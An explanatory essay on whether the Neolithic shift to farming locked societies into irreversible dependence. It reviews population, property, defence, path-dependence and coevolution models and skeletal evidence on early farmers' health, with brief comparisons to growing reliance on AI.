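# Can a beneficial technology lock a society into irreversible dependence? Evidence from the first farmers and from AI

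## What irreversible dependence on a technology means

A society is irreversibly dependent on a technology when giving it up would cause losses so large that no one able to decide would accept them. The usual example is farming. Until about 12,000 years ago, all humans were foragers (or hunter-gatherers), who lived mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Then some groups in several parts of the world independently began to live by growing plants and keeping animals, a change archaeologists call the Neolithic transition. Farming fed far more people from the same land, and most societies that took it up never went back. Many writers hold that it also made individual lives worse. If it did, and these societies could not have gone back, then a useful technology led people into a condition they would not have chosen.

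Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same worry today. People and institutions now leave to AI systems some tasks they used to do and decisions they used to make themselves, and some writers ask whether they could ever take them back.

### Dependence and lock-in

Most dependence is ordinary and harmless. A city that depends on its buses would suffer without them, but it could replace them with trams. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a test for the more serious kind. They call a social change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. They draw on an earlier definition by Verbruggen, in which a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time and people could undo them only at enormous cost or not at all. The change must also create, damage or destroy something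 that nothing else could replace.

Electricity is the main example of irreversible dependence. Eliminating it today would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale, because healthcare and international trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons created irreversible dependence in a different way. Nobody relies on them in daily life, but their invention made a lasting change to what each great power has to fear from the others.

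Lock-in is the process that leads to irreversible dependence, in which earlier choices make the alternatives steadily harder to adopt until they are out of reach in practice. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) distinguishes lock-in from path dependency, a looser idea in which past decisions make some later choices harder than others but still possible.

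Irreversible dependence on a technology does not imply that adopting it was a bad choice. Manufacturers have put the QWERTY layout on keyboards since the typewriters of the 1870s, but its survival alone does not show whether it is a good layout. Similarly, whether early farmers could have gone back to foraging is a separate question from whether farming hurt them, and proof on one would not settle the other.

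### Three senses of "cannot go back"

A change can be irreversible because something needed to undo it no longer physically exists. Nobody can again hunt the elephant bird, a flightless bird three metres tall that vanished from Madagascar about 1,500 years ago, when, according to the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Sapiens* (2014), the first humans arrived. Little about farming is irreversible in this strong sense. Wild plants and game survive in many places, and even the crops can revert. The archaeologist Bruce Smith points out in *Low-Level Food Production* (2001) that if people stopped sowing and managing domesticated seed plants, natural selection would gradually remove the traits that mark them as domesticated. Losing the detailed knowledge of local plants and animals that foragers need comes closer to a physical barrier, but people can relearn it.

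More often, a society could give up the technology, but the result would be disastrous. Harari puts the world's population at 5 to 8 million foragers around 10,000 BC and at some 250 million farmers by the first century AD. If the earlier figure was near the most that foraging could feed, a world that abandoned farming in Roman times could have kept about 3 in every 100 farmers alive. This estimate is rough, because foragers may have been well short of that limit, but even if foraging could have fed ten times as many people, most would have been left without food.

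A much smaller loss can also keep a society from giving up a technology. Harari imagines a village that takes up ploughing and grows from 100 people to 110, and asks which ten would volunteer to starve so that the others could return to the old life. Although only one villager in eleven would die and the rest might live better afterwards, the village keeps the plough. The definition above therefore depends on what the people able to decide would accept, not on the size of the total loss.

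Harari's example assumes that the return happens all at once. A village that shrank over several generations, through fewer births or emigration, could return without anyone starving. To rule out a gradual return as well, the argument needs a further condition, such as neighbours who keep farming and growing in number.

Finally, a few people may be able to go back when their society cannot. One family can leave its fields and live off the forest, but a million families would soon run out of wild food. Foraging stayed workable for a very long time. According to *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, foragers still occupied a third of the globe in AD 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America, and some of them had watched their neighbours farm and refused to copy them. Refusing to take up farming is different from giving it up, but some farming groups did give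 it up. These cases show that return was physically possible, but not that a dense farming state could have done the same.

### The change from foraging to farming

The earliest evidence of farming comes from the Fertile Crescent, an arc from the Levant through south-eastern Turkey to western Iran. The oldest cereals whose form shows domestication are about 12,000 to 11,000 years old, according to *Let's go fishing* (Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues, 2021), which counts at least eleven regions of the world as independent centres of domestication. People independently domesticated maize and beans in Central America, potatoes and llamas in South America, and sugar cane and bananas in New Guinea. By the first century AD, according to Harari, most people in most of the world were farmers.

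The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe named this change the "Neolithic revolution" in the 1930s. In a passage that Smith quotes, Childe called the revolution "the climax of a long process", although the name suggests speed. He wrote that archaeologists had to present the process as one event because they could detect only the result.

Smith measured how long societies took to move from domestication to agriculture. Domestication is a change in a plant or animal under human control of its reproduction. Agriculture, in Smith's usage, is an economy that relies heavily on domesticated species, with a threshold somewhere between 30 and 50 per cent of the year's calories. In Mexico people had domesticated squash by 8000 BC, but villages living on maize, beans and squash appeared only around 2500 BC, some 5,500 years later. The gap was about 4,000 years in eastern North America and perhaps 3,000 or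 more in the Near East. During these periods people grew some of their food but took most of it from the wild. Smith regards these mixed economies as lasting solutions in their own right and objects to treating them as an unfinished transition to farming.

Not everyone accepts that farming developed this slowly in the Fertile Crescent. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, describes a long-running dispute between a rapid, localised model and a slow, dispersed one, with prevailing opinion regularly shifting between them. Ahedo and colleagues, however, list the slow process among the few points on which the field now broadly agrees. *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* dates the full transition from mobile foraging to settled farming and herding in Southwest Asia to roughly 13,000–7000 BC.

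A slow transition to farming matters for lock-in because people who still took most of their food from the wild must have kept the skills and territory that foraging requires. Farming therefore probably became irreversible long after the first sowing, without any single generation deciding that it should.

Archaeologists disagree about whether adopting agriculture was irreversible. Peter Bellwood has likened it to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, a commitment with no turning back. Smith considers this one-way boundary an assumption that scholars brought to the evidence. Both drew on the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a compilation of data on recent societies around the world. Denham and Donohue reexamined it in *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers* to find out how the same data could support such different conclusions.

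How much a society depends on farming varies with its region and crops. Societies that grow cereals depend on farming for 78 per cent of their living on average, against 64 per cent for those that rely on root crops and trees, where dependence varies much more from one society to another. Africa and Eurasia have very few societies in between foraging and farming, while North America and the wet tropics have many. Denham and Donohue think that livestock best explains the contrast between the cereal regions. In their account, crops in Africa and Eurasia fed the animals and animals manured the fields, which made each harder to give up, while North American maize growers went on hunting and fishing for their meat. If they are right, it was the combination of grain and herds that people found hard to leave, rather than farming in general. The evidence for this is indirect, since the *Atlas* mostly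 describes societies after colonial contact, and Denham and Donohue warn against reading its patterns straight back into prehistory.

### The claim that farming was a trap

The best-known case against farming is *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987), an essay for *Discover* magazine by the American geographer Jared Diamond. Diamond blames agriculture for social and sexual inequality, disease and despotism, and cites skeletons that seem to show people became shorter and sicker after farming began. Diamond argues that because an elite gained and most people lost, we need to explain "how we got trapped".

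In this explanation, the number of foragers slowly rose as the ice ages ended, and bands had to choose between limiting their numbers and growing more food. Those that grew more food enjoyed a brief abundance until their population caught up with it. By then they outnumbered the bands that had limited their numbers, and they drove those bands off or killed them, because "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter".

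Harari calls the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud" and argues that people drifted into it. In his account, they camped beside wild wheat for four weeks at harvest, a generation later for five, then six, and eventually they stayed. They learned to save seed, hoe and weed. They expected each step to make life easier, but with more food they had more children, who ate the surplus. The oasis of Jericho supported about a hundred well-fed foragers around 13,000 BC and a cramped village of 1,000 sicker people around 8500 BC. By the time life had become worse, nobody remembered another way of living, and there were too many people to feed without fields. Harari calls this the "luxury trap", in which a comfort becomes a habit, then a necessity, and brings new obligations.

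In Harari's main account, people blundered into farming while looking for comfort, whereas in Diamond's they were already short of food. This difference affects what "worse off" means. If population growth forced foragers into farming, then comparing the first farmers with the well-fed foragers of an earlier age is unfair to farming. The proper comparison is with the lives those crowded foragers would have led without farming, which we can't learn from skeletons.

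Harari allows for a third possibility, that people may have begun to cultivate wheat to feed the builders of a temple and knowingly accepted harder lives for it, in which case nobody defrauded them. At Göbekli Tepe in south-eastern Turkey, foragers raised carved stone pillars around 9500 BC, about thirty kilometres from the hills where one variety of domesticated wheat originated.

The older, opposing view is that farming did more good than harm. Diamond calls this view "progressivist" and summarises it fairly enough: planted crops yield far more per acre than wild ones, stored food frees time, and free time gave the world the Parthenon and the B-minor Mass. The blog post *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) replies to Diamond more bluntly. Its full title makes an exception for the seven billion people who owe their existence to farming, and the post complains that Diamond never defines a "mistake"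 or describes what a successful species would look like. Harari accepts that farming increased the population but denies that this settles the question. He argues that a species can multiply while its members suffer, and that a girl who starved in first-century China gained nothing from the comforts of people born 2,000 years later. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a column on economic history, accepts that farming brought more inequality and domination, doubts that foragers were any less violent, and doesn't judge whether farming was good overall.

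The disagreement over whether farming was beneficial is partly about values, which archaeological evidence cannot settle. It depends on whether farming is judged by the number of lives it supports or by how good the average life is, and over how many centuries. But critics and defenders agree on more than they seem to. The strongest point in farming's favour is that billions of people exist only because of it, which is also why giving it up would be ruinous.

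### The comparison with AI

Comparisons between AI and the Neolithic transition are now common, but they make different points. Some concern only the size of the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2016 definition of "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others emphasize benefits. *Information Farming* (2026) likens generative AI to the move from gathering food to growing it, and stresses farming's higher yields and greater food security.

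The environmental campaigner Tony Lowes raises the worry about a trap in an Irish Examiner opinion piece, *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* Lowes responds to an expert on an online AI course run by Ireland's Law Society, who compared AI's impact to the shift from hunting and gathering to agriculture. Lowes notes that once a community had committed to farming and grown, it found it very hard to go back to hunting and gathering, and fears that people could "sleepwalk" into a working life that serves the system better than it serves them. Lowes also concedes that very few people would seriously want a world without agriculture. Some researchers go further with the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

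Farming increased the population beyond what other ways of getting food could support. AI has no such direct effect on population, so if dependence on it becomes irreversible, it will have to be for some reason other than population growth, the reason in Harari's example of the ten extra villagers. Electricity may be a closer comparison, since hospitals depend on it even though it didn't first have to increase the number of people they treat.

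### Four questions

The claim that a beneficial technology can trap a society bundles together four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Did the technology help the people who adopted it, at the time and by their own standards?
2. Did it later harm individuals, even while the society as a whole grew larger or richer?
3. What removed the way back? The candidates include a larger population, lost skills, lost land or institutions, and rivals who kept using the technology.
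4. Did anyone ever return, and if so, was it a handful of people or a whole society, and at what cost?

Whether a technology harms its users and whether they can give it up are separate questions. Electricity has helped its users enormously, and they could not now do without it. A technology can also harm people who are still able to give it up, in which case they may stop using it. Diamond's trap requires both harm and an inability to go back, and a good argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for both.

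## Models of why farming was hard to leave

Most models of the Neolithic transition are meant to explain why farming began. Why people kept farming is a separate question, and a model that is wrong about the first can still be right about the second. Pryor (2004), in *From Foraging to Farming*, considers the exact origins of agriculture unimportant and wants to explain why some societies came to depend on it so much more heavily than before. Pryor also complains that most major theories are either untestable or inconsistent with the evidence. It is therefore useful to ask what each mechanism assumes and what finding would count against it.

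### Population growth

The simplest mechanism is population growth beyond what foraging can feed. Suppose that 1,000 people live in a valley, the most that foraging there can feed. They take up farming, and their number grows by 0.5 per cent a year. After *t* years the valley holds 1,000 × 1.005^*t* people.

| Years of farming | People in the valley | Share that foraging could feed |
|---|---|---|
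| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 1,283 | 78% |
| 100 | 1,647 | 61% |
| 200 | 2,712 | 37% |
| 500 | about 12,100 | 8% |

At this rate the population takes about 139 years to double, so each generation could fail to notice that it is making a return to foraging harder. But after only one of the five centuries, a return would already leave about four in ten people without food.

A gradual return is possible in theory. If the population of 12,100 shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, it would be back to 1,000 after about another 500 years. About twenty generations would have to stick to the plan, and most people would have to go on farming for nearly all of that time.

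The idea goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it has used up any gain in food. On this account, the valley's farmers end up about as poor as the foragers were, but twelve times as numerous. Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, object that the first farmers should then have eaten better for a while before falling back to the old level, whereas their skeletons suggest that they ate worse than foragers for a long time. A population trap could therefore be real without explaining why farming made people worse off.

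In 1965, the economist Ester Boserup reversed Malthus's argument. She argued that population growth pushes people to work the land harder and adopt new methods, so the number of people the land can feed also grows. This makes a return to foraging even harder, because each improvement lets more people live on land whose wild food has not increased.

Mark Cohen argued in 1977 that population pressure began among the foragers, whose numbers had grown so much by the end of the last ice age that a food crisis more or less forced them to farm. Rowthorn and Seabright doubt this, because foragers had ways to limit their numbers, including infanticide. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, add evidence from burials that farming in the Levant followed almost eight centuries of stationary or even falling population. If they are right,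 Cohen's explanation of the start of farming is doubtful, but the valley example still holds, because it only requires the population to grow after farming begins.

In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer (2023) draw on work by the economist Jacob Weisdorf to model when people take up farming and when they can still give it up. When the population is small, foraging yields more food than farming for the same work. As the population grows, each additional forager finds less, while each additional farmer produces roughly the same amount as long as there is plenty of spare land. At some population density, people do better by farming a little alongside foraging. They can stop farming again if their numbers fall or the game recovers. They become locked in only later, when there are more people than the surrounding land could feed through foraging.

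The mechanism's weak point is that it depends on how fast early farmers multiplied. In eastern North America, on Smith's dates, some 4,000 years passed between the first domesticated crops and real reliance on agriculture. At 0.5 per cent a year, 1,000 people would have become about 460 billion in that time. So either growth was much slower while people still lived mainly on wild food, or famine, disease and emigration kept undoing it. At 0.05 per cent a year, the valley would hold fewer than 1,300 people after 500 years, and most of them could still go back to living on wild food.

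Evidence that a dense farming population switched to foraging on the same land without many deaths or much emigration would count against the population ratchet, because it would mean wild food could support far more people than the model assumes. If a farming population stayed below the number foraging could support for centuries and still didn't go back, something other than the ratchet must have kept them farming.

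### The return on an hour's work

A shortage of wild food explains why a whole society could not return to foraging, but not why families didn't gradually return earlier, while there was still enough wild food for them. Bowles (2011) tested the obvious explanation, that farming was an easier way to get food, in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*.

Bowles compared the calories people get from an hour of farming and an hour of foraging, using data mostly on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools. The hours include processing, such as husking and grinding, and the extra work needed to replace seed and grain lost in storage. Cereals yielded an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour and wild foods 1,662, so farming returned 63 per cent as much as foraging. The figure falls to 58 or 59 per cent after allowing for the months a farmer waits for the harvest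 and the risk of losing a whole year's food at once.

This evidence is indirect, and the average for wild foods rests on only five populations. Most of the likely errors, however, make early farming look better relative to foraging than it was. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops that people had been improving for thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want. Land shortage among recent farmers makes farming look worse, and Bowles raised the farming figures by about 8 per cent to allow for it. The claim that early cereals were no better than foraging seems much more reliable than the exact ratio.

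Planting a small plot could make sense even if farming's average hourly return was low, because the plot only had to beat the worst wild food it would replace. Once farming supplied most of the food, people gathered only the best wild foods, and another hour spent on those should have yielded more than another hour on a poorer, more distant field. On this reasoning, people should have kept returning to a mixed diet. Bowles accepts that hourly returns do not explain why foraging nearly disappeared, and looks instead to farmers' faster population growth and greater military strength.

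This makes farming's persistence more puzzling than the population argument alone would suggest. If someone showed that early crops, grown with stone tools on good soil, returned more food per hour of work than the wild foods nearby, much of the puzzle would go away, because people would have had a good reason to keep farming.

### Property

Bowles and Choi try to explain how people could take up farming even if they got less from it than from foraging. Many foragers share large catches with the whole group. Under the same rule, a farmer would clear, sow and weed a field and then have to share the harvest with everyone else, so farming needs private property. Private property is also easier to establish among farmers, because it is much clearer who owns a field or a grain store than who owns a herd of wild gazelle.

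In an earlier version of their theory, Bowles and Choi argued that farming and private property arose together and that neither alone could have driven the other (Santa Fe Institute, 2013). By 2019 they thought property had usually come first. In this version, settled foragers at unusually rich sites began to treat houses and stored goods as belonging to families, and some of them later extended the rule to crops.

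In the model, people meet in pairs, and each brings some food. Sharers split food equally with other sharers and fight anyone known for refusing to share. Owners keep what they produced, defend it, and normally leave other people's food alone. Owning pays only if enough others do it too, and the share of owners at which it starts to pay is

[*v*(1 − *μ*) + *c*(1 + *μ*)] / 2*c*

where *v* is the value of the food, *c* is the cost of losing a fight over it (which is larger than *v*), and *μ* is the chance that an owner will dispute someone else's possession. Say that the food is worth 1 and a lost fight costs 2. If possession of wild food is murky and owners dispute it 80 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of the group must be owners before owning pays. If they dispute farmed food only 20 per cent of the time, the tipping point drops to 80 per cent. These values are invented, but they show why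 a shift to property was unlikely anywhere, and less unlikely where goods were easy to mark as one's own.

The same formula is hard to use as an explanation of lock-in, because it puts the tipping point above one half whatever the value of the food or the harm from losing a fight. It therefore takes more than half the group to establish private property and less than half to undo it. In the example, a farming group of owners would return to sharing if just over 20 per cent of them began to share. They would also stop farming, since in this model farming isn't worthwhile among sharers. Farming does make property more stable, because owners who still foraged would return to sharing after only 5 per cent had defected. But overall the model better explains why farming began so rarely than why people did not leave it. Bowles and Choi explain farming's later success by factors outside the model: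 farmers had more children, and their states eventually had stronger armies.

Two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, gave up farming soon after they started. About half a century ago they planted some rice, but the rest of the group harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone, as with any large haul of food.

Bowles and Choi also point to data on 870 small-scale societies. About 23 per cent get 15 per cent or less of their food from farming, another 23 per cent get at least 85 per cent, and only 21 per cent get between 35 and 65 per cent. If people simply moved their labour to wherever it brought the best return, one would expect more societies to combine farming with other sources of food. This is suggestive, but Denham and Donohue found that the shortage of mixed economies occurs mostly in Africa and Eurasia, and they attribute it to livestock rather than property.

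A weakness of the model is that it can accommodate nearly any outcome. Foragers in California had private boats, stores and bead money but never took up farming, and the model allows for such societies too. Its claim about the order of events is easier to test. If archaeologists found early villages that farmed for many generations while pooling their harvests, property could not have been the condition for farming that Bowles and Choi take it to be. The model also relies on many people deviating by chance at once, which is plausible in a band of a dozen households but much less so in a village of a hundred families. Bowles and Choi concede this and suggest that people in larger villages may have talked the change through.

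*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When growing numbers or frequent raids push people into larger settlements, they quarrel more over who gets what. In some places, people can settle those quarrels better by growing crops than by foraging, even if farming produces no more food. Where people farmed mainly for this reason, they could have returned to foraging once smaller groups became safe again.

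### Defence and neighbours

Rowthorn and Seabright look at conflict between groups rather than within them. Foragers under attack can flee into the forest, but farmers have houses, herds and stores to lose. So farmers build walls, stand guard and patrol, which takes time away from producing food. Their weapons and fighters also threaten their neighbors, who then have to arm as well.

The model has two equal-sized groups, each dividing its labour between hunting, farming and what Rowthorn and Seabright call warfare, which covers only guarding and stealing. If farm produce is sufficiently easier to steal than game, an improvement in farming can leave both groups with less to eat, because the labour diverted to guarding would have produced more food than the improvement adds. Consumption falls at first as farming improves, and recovers once farming is productive enough to make up for the labour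 used to defend it. Three of the four worked cases have such a dip, and at its lowest point guarding and stealing take up 22, 33 or 55 per cent of all labour, depending on the case. Rowthorn and Seabright call the last figure rather extreme.

Each group adopts the improvement anyway, because adopting leaves it better off whatever the other group does. In an example from the most extreme case, a group that adopts a small improvement alone gains 2.51 units of food for each unit by which farming productivity rises, and the other group loses 2.87. If both adopt, each loses 0.36. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

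In this calculation, the choice is whether to adopt one small improvement, and the loser forfeits food. But a group that gave up farming altogether would risk losing its land. The table scores the standard of living of two imaginary groups in neighbouring valleys, where 100 is what each has when both forage. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters. Each cell gives our group's score first and the neighbours' second.

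| | Neighbours forage | Neighbours farm |
|---|---|---|
| **Our group forages** | 100, 100 | 40, 110 |
| **Our group farms** | 110, 40 | 90, 90 |

Both groups now farm and score 90. They would prefer the top left cell, but if our group returns to foraging alone, its score drops to 40. To live by foraging, it has to become much smaller and hold much more land. Bowles and Choi cite estimates that one hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories for a family of five, while recent foragers use about 60 square kilometres for a family of that size. Nobody can fence or guard that much land. The neighbours, whose numbers are still growing, see unused land and plough it. Our group therefore keeps farming, and the neighbours do too, for the same reason.

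Harari's village with the plough could have given up farming gradually, but not with neighbours like these. A binding agreement between all the groups within reach would solve the problem, as would a refuge that no farmer wants, such as a swamp or a mountainside.

Rowthorn and Seabright's model assumes that farm goods are easier to steal than wild ones, while Bowles and Choi's assumes that they are easier to own. Both can be true, because the other villagers know who owns a full granary, but raiders can also find it easily. If raiding was common, though, it would reduce the advantage that Bowles and Choi see in farming.

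Physical evidence for defence includes the walls of Jericho and a massive ditch there, which people cut into the rock without metal tools. Banpo, a small Neolithic village in central China, had a ditch on a similar scale. Guard duty leaves few traces, so a site without walls proves little. A better test would be an island with a single farming community and nobody to fear. Farmers there would not have needed extra guards or risked losing their land, so they should have eaten better and found it easier to give up farming. If they were as badly nourished as farmers elsewhere and found farming just as hard to give up, defence was not the cause. Groups that gave up farming in the middle of farming country and kept their territory would also be evidence against the table.

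### Increasing returns

The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the idea of path dependence in the 1980s to explain how an inferior technology can become dominant and remain so. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout already on the machines, so manufacturers kept building it. Arthur modelled a choice between technologies that each become more rewarding as more people use them. A few early choices, made for accidental reasons, can give one technology a lead, and later users then choose it too, even if everyone would have been better off with the other.

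Suppose a valley has 100 families that can each forage or farm. Foraging is worth 10 points to a family, plus 1 point for every ten families that forage, because they can hunt together and help each other. Farming is worth 8 points, plus 1 for every ten families that farm. If everyone forages, each family gets 20 points, and if everyone farms, each gets 18. But once more than 60 families farm, any family choosing for itself does better by farming. The rest then switch too, and the valley stays at 18 points per family unless more than 40 families return to foraging together.

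Nobody in this valley would starve if everyone went back to foraging, but they keep farming because no family wants to go first. A chief or a village meeting could in principle solve that problem, so path dependence locks a society in much less firmly than the population ratchet does.

It is also unclear that early farming had increasing returns of this kind. Bowles and Choi think it unlikely, at least before large-scale irrigation, because a family's barley grows about as well whether or not the neighbours plant barley too. They think the benefit of having more people farm came from property rules. Returns can also increase over time, because a crop improves the longer people grow it. Bowles notes that 46 per cent of the harvest from a stand of wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with 76 per cent for modern domesticated einkorn. Wild foods did not improve in this way, so the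 longer a society farmed, the less attractive foraging became relative to farming.

If path dependence mattered, similar places should have ended up with different ways of life, as New Guinea and Australia did. New Guinea had farmers by about 7,000 years ago. Australians were in contact with farmers in the region and lived partly on land well suited to the same crops, but they kept foraging until the late eighteenth century. Diamond has argued that Australia lacked suitable species. Bowles and Choi reject this because Australians gathered many of the plants that people in Melanesia grew. If soil, climate and the available species turned out to predict quite accurately who farmed, there would be little left for early accidents to explain.

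### People and crops changing each other

In all of these models the crop itself is passive. Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Plant Coevolution*, let it change too. Their computer model contains one human population and one plant species. Each grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, and each raises the carrying capacity of the other:

people the land can feed = people fed by the plant + people fed by everything else

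The plant's limit works in the same way, except that it can never exceed the space available.

In the model, people range from those who pick the plant only when they happen to pass it to those who weed, protect, store and sow it. The plants range from wild forms to forms that do best under human care. In each round, the types that suit current conditions become more common. As long as other foods feed more people than the plant does, people who take little trouble over it become more common. Once the plant feeds more people than everything else combined, those who depend on it become more common instead. They look after it better, so there are more plants, which feed more people.

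Angourakis and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 combinations of settings. It was hard to produce runs in which both people and plants shifted to strong dependence, and they call that outcome unlikely across the settings tried. Plants changed more readily than people, which would fit a world with many domesticated species but few independent origins of agriculture. A few runs never settled and kept moving in and out of dependence. The settings do not come from any real case, so the share of runs with each outcome is not an estimate of how likely farming was in history.

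In some runs, people came to depend on a plant even though each changed plant was worth only half as much to them as a wild one. The changed plants were so numerous that together they were still worth more than all other food. This result bears directly on the idea of a trap, because it shows that a partnership can keep growing while each plant contributes less.

But the thresholds in the model can be crossed in either direction, so the two populations can separate again if the crop fails often enough or other food becomes plentiful. To explain why that rarely happened, Angourakis and colleagues argue that foraging becomes harder as farming grows. Adults who spend their days in the fields teach their children less about hunting and gathering, and some of that expertise can disappear within a generation. Settled people also use up the wild food within walking distance, and the harvest may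 fall when they should be hunting. These explanations are plausible, but the simulations did not test them. The model represents them only through a setting for how much other food the most crop-dependent people can still get.

*Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* describes an extreme case of coevolution in insects that have farmed fungi for more than 20 million years. In many of these species, the crop is the only food that the larvae or adults eat. Humans are much less dependent on their crops, because they can still digest wild food. They lose the knowledge and land they would need for foraging, but they have some chance of getting both back.

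Archaeologists could use bones, plant remains and tools to test whether foraging decays in this way. If people kept taking the same range of game and wild plants, just as successfully, for centuries after a crop began supplying most of their calories, the human half of the mechanism would be wrong. Evidence that former farmers took up foraging again quickly and with little hardship would also count against it.

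### Reinforcing cycles

Lenton and Scheffer combine many of these processes into loops, in which each step strengthens the next and the last strengthens the first. People who settle down can have larger families than people who move camp. More people need more food, so they farm more, and farming keeps them in one place. Children can do useful work in a field but rarely on a hunt, which gives farmers another reason to have them. A larger population also produces more inventors, whose improvements increase the harvest, which in turn increases the population.

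Other feedback loops involve the landscape. Farmers burn forest to make fields and pasture. Their animals eat the tree saplings, and the open land burns more easily, which keeps the trees from returning. Foragers lose land and wild food. In the valley example, foraging could always feed 1,000 people. If clearing the forest halved the wild food, foraging could feed only 500, which after 500 years of farming would be 4 per cent of the population instead of 8.

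Feedback loops are easy to draw, though, and the arrows don't show how strong each effect is. Lenton and Scheffer say they aimed to put existing hypotheses in a common form, not to decide between them. They cite a measured strength for only one of the farming loops, the one that runs through invention. A comparison of pre-industrial societies put its gain at about 0.25. On the usual definition of gain, such a loop makes an initial change about a third larger and then levels off. Malthus's loop, in which more people means less food for each, works against it.

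A reinforcing loop can also run backwards. If an epidemic halves a village's population, there are fewer people to work the fields but also fewer to feed, so the survivors need less farmland and may find enough wild food again. The loops explain why change can be fast in either direction, but they lock a society into farming only when combined with something that does not reverse as the population falls, such as the loss of forest or skills. Pollen and animal bones from abandoned farmland can be used to test whether the loss of forest lasted. If trees and game came back within a generation or two after the farmers left, clearing the land did not prevent a return to foraging for long.

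## Skeletons and ancient DNA on the health of early farmers

Rowthorn and Seabright built their model partly to explain why early farmers were badly nourished, and Diamond's case against farming also relies on the belief that they were. The evidence for this belief comes from skeletons. Geneticists can now read DNA from many of the same bones, and their results make the decline in health look smaller, less widespread and harder to blame on farming alone.

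### What bones and teeth record

A skeleton mostly preserves information about childhood. The most common measure is adult height, which researchers estimate from the length of a long bone, usually the thighbone. Children who are short of food or often ill grow less, and if they don't catch up before their bones stop growing, they stay short for life. But genes account for about 80 per cent of the variation in height within many modern populations.

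Teeth and skulls carry more specific marks. Enamel defects are bands of thin enamel that form when illness, malnutrition or weaning disrupts a tooth's growth. Porous lesions are small holes in the roof of the eye sockets or the vault of the skull that appear when bone marrow expands in response to infection, poor diet or chronic disease. Neither kind of mark is enough to identify which of these causes produced it.

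Cavities are mainly evidence about diet, because mouth bacteria turn sugar and starch into acid. According to *Recent Microbial Evolutionary Insights From Metagenomics*, the mix of bacteria in people's mouths changed after they adopted farming. But *Streptococcus mutans*, a species closely linked to cavities today, is rare in ancient samples and expanded only about 500 to 600 years ago, when people began to eat more sugar. Much of today's tooth decay therefore probably has little to do with the first cereals.

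Infections are the hardest health problems to detect in skeletons. Tuberculosis and leprosy can deform bone over years, but a disease that kills within days leaves no trace on it.

### The case for decline

In 1984 George Armelagos and Mark Cohen, who had earlier argued that population pressure forced foragers to farm, published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. The book drew on more than 20 studies and reported that health worsened and nutritional disease increased as societies took up farming. According to *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (2011), an article from Emory University, the book was controversial at first, but most specialists soon accepted its conclusion.

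According to the same article, Amanda Mummert, Armelagos and colleagues reviewed newer studies from China, Southeast Asia, the Americas and Europe and found that height and health declined whatever the crop. Mummert blamed dependence on a few foods and infections that spread more easily in crowded settlements. But Mummert pointed out that on the coasts of North America crops may only have supplemented seafood, so settling down, rather than farming, could have made people shorter there.

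Some of the reported declines in height were large. In western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, early farmers seemed to be about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them, which is as big as the gap in men's average height between the shortest and tallest European countries today.

Such comparisons have two weaknesses. They sort people into foragers and farmers, although many societies spent thousands of years in between. They also assume that the farmers descended from the foragers, but in much of Europe they mostly did not, because farming arrived with migrants whose ancestors came from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey. If a shorter people replaces a taller one, average height falls even if everyone is healthy.

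### When people became shorter

In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues arranged 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites by date to avoid dividing people into foragers and farmers. In most regions, bodies had begun to shrink before farming. Height then changed differently in each of the seven regions.

| Region | How farming began | What happened to height |
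|---|---|---|
| Levant | Slowly, with local plants and animals | Men became shorter from about 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then height was stable; women changed little |
| China | Slowly, with local crops | Stable, until women became shorter after 3,000 years ago |
| Southern Europe | Fairly quickly, 8,000 to 7,500 years ago | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then stable |
| Central Europe | With migrants from the Balkans | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago |
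| Northern Europe | Late, because the climate suited the crops badly | Rose from 7,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | As a package from the Levant, about 7,500 years ago | No clear trend |
| South Asia | With a mixture of local and imported species | Fell throughout the past 10,000 years |

South Asia fits the traditional account best. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* cites an estimate that men there became about 9 cm shorter after adopting food production, although it notes that uneven data make comparison with other regions difficult. In Southern Europe, the decline in height began some 2,000 years before the first farmers arrived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* also describes trends in the central Mediterranean that began millennia before the transition to farming and continued for millennia after it.

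The men's decline began before farming but could still be related to it. People in the Levant were settling down and eating more wild grain long before they had domesticated crops, and they began to cultivate cereals more intensively about 13,000 years ago. The decline lasted until about 9,000 years ago, so a narrower diet and more crowded living could have caused part of it.

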